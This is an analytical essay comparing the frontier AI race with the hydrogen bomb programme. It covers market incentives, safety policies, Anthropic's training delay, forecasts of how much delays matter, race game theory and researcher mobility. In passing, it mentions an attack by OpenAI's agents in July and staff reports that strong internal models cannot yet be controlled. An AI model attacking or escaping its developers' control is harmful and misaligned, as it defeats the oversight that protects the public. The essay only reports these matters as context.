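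Some economists find that markets reward caution. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the firms that buy access to AI bear some of the costs when it goes wrong, so a developer can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among these buyers generally raises spending on safety. This is a good reason to expect developers to prevent failures that hurt their customers, such as a chatbot embarrassing a bank, but a weaker reason to expect protection against disasters whose victims are not customers. The finding also concerns competition among buyers, not among the companies building frontier models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that a firm may hold its product back to learn from a rival's mistakes, but in their model too, a strong first-mover advantage brings back the race to the bottom.

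### How Google answered ChatGPT

OpenAI was founded to counter Google, and seven years later Google had to respond to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported in December that Google's managers told staff the company had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people wrong answers. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

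Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who had tested Bard asked the company not to launch it. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's technology into its own search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

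Google had been more cautious than OpenAI about releasing chatbots, and OpenAI, which was founded out of fear of Google, made it less cautious. In terms of the example, a was positive and r was negative. A defender of OpenAI could reply that Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these systems, and that Google would surely have released something before long. So ChatGPT probably affected when Google released a chatbot and how much risk it accepted, more than whether it released one at all. That was still harmful if Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic had held back its own first chatbot in 2022, but that did not prevent the rush.

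### The price of staying in

Keeping up with rivals costs money, and investors expect a return. OpenAI gave up its pure nonprofit form to raise billions, and Anthropic has gone further by selling shares to the public. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

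A small company that studies safety a little behind the frontier could not justify a price like that. Investors are paying for rapid growth, and Anthropic's managers will now hear from them whenever growth disappoints. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh its mission against profit, but they don't have to choose the mission in any particular case.

Eleven days after the sale, Anthropic announced its training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is better evidence than a cynic would have predicted, but a delay that let a rival take the company's customers would be a harder test.

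### What rivals copied, and what lasted

The developers can also point to rivals adopting similar safety policies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework built on the same idea that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish policies of this kind.

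Anthropic can't take all the credit. The evaluation group now called METR had worked out the idea and was promoting it at the same time, and the British government had pressed companies to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Neither was training frontier models. If outsiders could have spread the practice almost as well, less of r depends on Anthropic being in the race.

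The companies also weakened the most demanding part of their policies, which could have forced one of them to stop while others carried on. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The companies kept the policy documents, the tests and the published reports.

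That pattern fits the pressure from recruits that Amodei relies on. A rival that loses a recruit because Anthropic publishes its risk reports can start publishing its own within a few months at modest expense. But a recruit's remark would not persuade that rival to give up a six-month lead.

The newest example is embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, and by mid-November OpenAI had signed up four assessors, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI had its own reasons to do so, though, after its agents' attack in July. Evaluators who can see inside a company could make later promises easier to believe, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

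### A delay of two or three days

In 1945 Teller thought he and his colleagues could delay the hydrogen bomb by "some years". Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the group decides how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The group originally used the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI already speeds up programmers, with revenue as another guide. From that point in the model, AI increasingly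 speeds up AI research. To judge a policy, the forecasters compare when the model reaches a milestone with the policy and without it. They are very unsure of the inputs, so they try a wide range of them and report the middle result.

The answer is so small because Anthropic delayed one stage of the work and continued the rest. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains the problem while discussing an OpenAI idea for limiting pretraining across the industry. While pretraining is paused, researchers keep finding better algorithms and improving the models they already have. The unused discoveries build up, so the company can catch up quickly once pretraining restarts. They could also leak to a competitor in the meantime.

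A shorter wait can delay progress more if it is repeated for every model. Lifland expects that Anthropic's 14-day rule, if it applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day rule by 126 days. Even these repeated waits would delay progress by months at most, because researchers would meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

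Three days is less than 1% of a year, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down.

Teller's figure and Lifland's cover different situations. Teller was guessing what would happen if the physicists who knew how to build the weapon declined to, at a time when no other country had even an atomic bomb. Lifland's figure is for one company postponing one step. The closest modern equivalent to Teller's case is a halt by every American developer, in which case a Chinese company might draw level in about six months. That delay is still much shorter than Teller's "some years", because the runner-up in AI is already close.

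The estimate of 2 to 3 days suggests that holding back achieves little, but it doesn't show that taking part does little harm. It leaves out everything else a company does to a field over several years, such as raising money, training staff and alarming its competitors. Lifland and colleagues also cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because its own AI helps with the research. A company like that can speed up the whole race. The small number does count against the suggestion that the delay was a great sacrifice, since it barely slowed the company's progress.

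### Is the forecast self-fulfilling?

Critics have long complained that companies call AI inevitable and then make it so. The complaint is strongest against a company that would have stopped if it had expected the others to stop, and the recent models help identify when that is likely.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose at any moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and both can hold back. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A simplified game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* produces the same pattern. If unsafe development carries less than about a 52% risk of ruin, everyone develops unsafely. Above about 92%, everyone develops safely, and between the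 two, either behaviour persists once established.

So the charge is partly right. At middling levels of danger, a founder who announces that nobody can stop the race helps decide whether it happens, as does one who persuades others that she would stop. At low levels of danger the charge is wrong, because the firms would race whatever anyone predicted. Most companies would say that today's AI is not dangerous enough to make racing irrational, and if they are right, the forecast accurately describes their interests.

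Gan is more pessimistic, concluding that a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold because each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in Gan's model choose one pace at the start and keep to it, so they can't punish a cheat by speeding up later. Real companies can do so if they notice the cheating in time, and embedded evaluators would help them notice. However, the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two players, and with five or ten companies, everyone's restraint depends on the least trusting company.

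Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a worse trap, in which, above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. It does so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda says in the University of Chicago article. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Each firm is then right that the others will carry on without it, but all of them would be better off if they all stopped.

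Parts of the forecast were true before anyone in the industry made it. DeepMind's founders had hardly any competition to react to in 2010, and if Sakharov was right, Stalin would have pursued the hydrogen bomb without an American example. The charge that the forecast made itself true fits OpenAI much better, since its founders cited a rival as their reason for starting and then gave that rival cause to hurry.

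## What changes when researchers can leave and found a rival?

One of the largest differences between AGI and the hydrogen bomb is how easily researchers can change employers or found new ones. Most of the companies now racing to build AGI began when somebody left an earlier developer or fell out with it, whereas nobody could have started a hydrogen bomb company in 1950.

### One employer

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material in the United States and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Nobody could build an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission. Scientists had to pass an FBI investigation before they saw secret data, and anyone who shared that data in order to injure the country could face death or life imprisonment.

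The Act did not forbid research on weapons, so a physicist could in principle have worked on the Super at a university desk. But he could not have patented a design, he would have had to report any useful invention to the Commission within sixty days, and he had no lawful way to get fuel for a test. A physicist who disagreed with the Commission could try to persuade it or refuse to work for it.

Many physicists refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. When Teller called physicists back to the weapons laboratories in March 1950, he told them they had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the subatomic particles many of them had been studying since the war. Hans Bethe had already turned him down. On 14 February he wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would take no part in discussing it,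 though he might change his mind if war broke out.

At the end of March, Bradbury described his recruiting difficulties in cables that Galison and Bernstein quote. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger, at Harvard, would not come as things stood, but might if Harvard's president, James Conant, told him it was appropriate. Bradbury also wanted four young theorists from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer directed, and complained that Oppenheimer had so far been "neutral". Conant and Oppenheimer had both opposed the weapon the previous autumn. Glover thought that a prominent person's refusal could matter far more than an obscure person's. Bradbury evidently agreed, since he wanted Conant's and Oppenheimer's approval almost as much as he wanted the physicists.

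Some people refused for personal rather than moral reasons. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) reprints notes in which Bradbury wrote that at least some people had stayed away because they did not want to work anywhere near Teller. Bradbury was answering a 1954 magazine article that gave Teller most of the credit for the bomb, so he had reason to be harsh.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, did more for recruitment than Teller's appeals had. Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to advise the project. Bethe went to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 hoping to prove that nobody could make such a weapon, as he recalled in an essay he wrote in secret in 1954 (Bethe 1982, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*). A proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well. He gave up that hope in the spring of 1951, when Teller and Ulam found a design that would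 work.

The refusals probably didn't delay the project much. The theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, and the young Berkeley physicist Herbert York flew in to offer help as soon as he heard that the laboratory was short of staff. Teller complained that autumn that he lacked people to do the calculations, but Bethe thought that no amount of work on the original design would have led to the successful one. The two men who found the successful design were already on the project. Nobody can say what Feynman would have contributed. John Wheeler, who set up a branch of the project at Princeton because "the men won't come to the work", asked Feynman again in 1951, and he declined again.

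### Teller's second laboratory

Teller came closest to founding a rival. He left Los Alamos in 1946, after Bradbury refused to promise him either twelve fission tests a year or a programme centred on the Super. According to Bradbury, he then persuaded several younger scientists to follow him to Chicago. After returning, he left again in September 1951 because he wanted an earlier date for the first full test and disliked Bradbury's choice of the man to run it. The Mike test took place on schedule without him.

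Teller was campaigning for a second weapons laboratory, with the Air Force's support. The Atomic Energy Commission resisted until Ernest Lawrence offered a cheap way to set one up. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) traces the offer to a former naval air station east of Berkeley, where Lawrence was already building a giant particle accelerator. Herbert York and other young physicists had also used the site to prepare a successful experiment for a 1951 bomb test. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, had opposed a second laboratory, but both later testified that having an existing site with able people helped to change their minds.

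Teller's departure from Los Alamos looks much like the start of a breakaway company. He quarrelled with the management, found a powerful backer and got the kind of laboratory he wanted. But he left because he thought Los Alamos was too slow, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's motive.

The parallel between Livermore and a rival AI company fails on ownership. Livermore opened in September 1952 as a branch of the University of California, which already ran Los Alamos for the Atomic Energy Commission. It had 123 staff and a first budget of $600,000, and its main job was to help Los Alamos with tests. The same government paid for both laboratories, shared its secrets with both and owned whatever they designed, so the new laboratory did not add another owner of hydrogen bombs. The Commission could have ended the competition if it had thought it dangerous.

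Livermore competed with Los Alamos on design. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes Livermore's designs as deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. The first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, yielded far less than their designers expected, and some observers called them "fizzles". Livermore's staff still grew to more than a thousand within about two years. Bethe wrote in 1954 that Livermore had not sped up Los Alamos and could not have done so, because Los Alamos had planned its next tests before Livermore existed.

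### Counteroffers before the first day

OpenAI's founders were worried about rival bids for their staff before they had announced the company. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" recruits at the field's main conference. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* does not include any of these offers, so it is unclear how many DeepMind made. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

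In February 2016 Greg Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying researchers. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to joining OpenAI but worried about the pay cut. Brockman was offering new recruits $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000. Musk told him to go higher, because OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best researchers.

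These figures are evidence that the founders' argument for putting AI in better hands helped them recruit, since people gave up large sums to join. Altman had also tried to keep money from distorting researchers' judgement. Under his June 2015 plan, they would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. OpenAI later gave its staff a stake in its own profits, which removed that protection.

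### Leaving to do it better

Each of the companies below has roots in an earlier developer.

| Company | Year | Whom the founders had left or opposed | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | To keep AGI out of one company's control |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | To do safety research on large models in a company that put safety first |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | To build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI |
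| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | To build safe superintelligence as its only product, shielded from commercial pressure |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | To make AI systems easier to understand and adapt |

Musk's founding of xAI is the closest repetition of the 2015 argument. He incorporated the company in March 2023 and about two weeks later signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. That July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic, so he would build it himself. This time he also distrusted OpenAI, which he had helped to found.

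Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had also held a senior post at OpenAI, as chief scientist. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left six months later. Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. Dario Amodei expressed the general attitude in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" and that people with their own vision should leave with colleagues they trust and carry it out.

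Neither Bethe nor George, the chemist in Williams's example, could leave and found a rival. Having that option makes the better-hands premise much easier to act on, and also easier to abuse. OpenAI's founders thought themselves safer than Google, Anthropic's thought themselves safer than OpenAI, and Musk distrusted most of them. Some of these judgements may be right, but the founders were judging themselves.

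A safety-minded founder also takes careful people away from the company he worries about. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic that month. If the company such people leave reaches AGI first, their departure may have made the outcome worse. Their new employer would have to influence that company from outside, which was the purpose of Amodei's Race to the Top.

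Some people leave because their employer is too cautious. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped to build. He founded Character.AI, and Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. He became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. His first departure resembles Teller's much more than Anthropic's founding does.

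### How freely people move

In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index, reports that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers go to Anthropic. That figure covers only people who leave, and most may well stay. In May 2025, before the 2026 departures, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

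New companies lose people too. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). The latest, Lilian Weng, resigned on 27 July because of exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI, where she had once run safety research, to lead research on recursive self-improvement.

Pay has risen enormously since Brockman drew up his list. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, by then a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that might be worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch joined the company in October, and the pay cut that had been a worry in 2016 now looks small by comparison. Amodei has reportedly warned Anthropic's staff that more and more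 recruits come for the money and not the mission, which matters because the company's case rests on the character of its people.

The law does little to stop researchers from leaving to compete with their employer. California, where most of the American developers are based, enforces almost no non-compete agreements. British law gives employers more control, and *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. That is longer than any American developer's usual lead over the next, so what such a researcher knows may be out of date by the time a rival can use it.

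### What a lead is worth

Researchers who change employers aren't allowed to take code or model weights, but they remember which ideas worked and which expensive experiments failed. Hassabis originally planned to build a lead and use it to work on safety at the end. He would now have to keep that lead while rivals hired the people who had created it, which weakens the first-builder premise.

Founders cannot take their old employer's computers with them, so a researcher who joins another leading developer may narrow the gap between the leaders faster than one who starts a company. For that reason, not every breakaway counts as a full new competitor. But founders with strong enough reputations can raise the money for computers, as Anthropic's did, and each new company that succeeds adds to the number that must agree before any of them can safely slow down.

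Researchers also take their know-how to other countries or keep it at home. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports research by the think tank Carnegie China. In 2025 about 40.6% of the field's top researchers worked in China, up from 27.1% three years earlier. Over the same period the American share dropped from 46.4% to 34.2%. The study attributes the change to Chinese researchers choosing to work at home. American export controls can keep chips from these researchers but can't stop them from using what they know.

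### What staff can demand

In 1950 the government had more bargaining power than any one scientist. Oppenheimer lost his place on the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and his security clearance two years later, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Without a clearance he could not work on weapons anywhere. A researcher who loses a job at one AI developer can usually find one at another, so employers have to listen to their researchers.

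In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to make money from a planned share sale, threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. The founders had set up the board as a safeguard that was meant to overrule the company for humanity's sake, but the staff blocked its decision by threatening to leave together.

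Companies have tried to limit what departing employees say. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. The condition was far milder than the 1946 Act, but it hid some of the information outsiders need to judge which company would handle AI better.

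Some staff now want to use their influence for caution. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said researchers have not found a way to control those models. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

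Both companies answered that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic to the delay in pretraining that Amodei announced six days later. It is hard to tell how much the staff influenced either decision, since OpenAI also had to respond to its agents' attack in July. Managers who expect to lose researchers over safety at least have a commercial reason to take the problem seriously.

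The threat to leave works best for employees who want their company to be as careful as a rival. It helps much less if they want everyone to stop, because any developer that could match their salary is also training new models. If one of them resigns, much as Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, somebody else will probably fill the post. If they resign together, they could delay one company for a while, but its rivals would try to hire them.

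Researchers' bargaining power may also be temporary, because it depends on the company needing them, and AI is already doing a growing part of the research. A company loses less when a researcher resigns if its models can do most of that person's work. Staff who want stricter limits therefore have more influence now than they are likely to have later.
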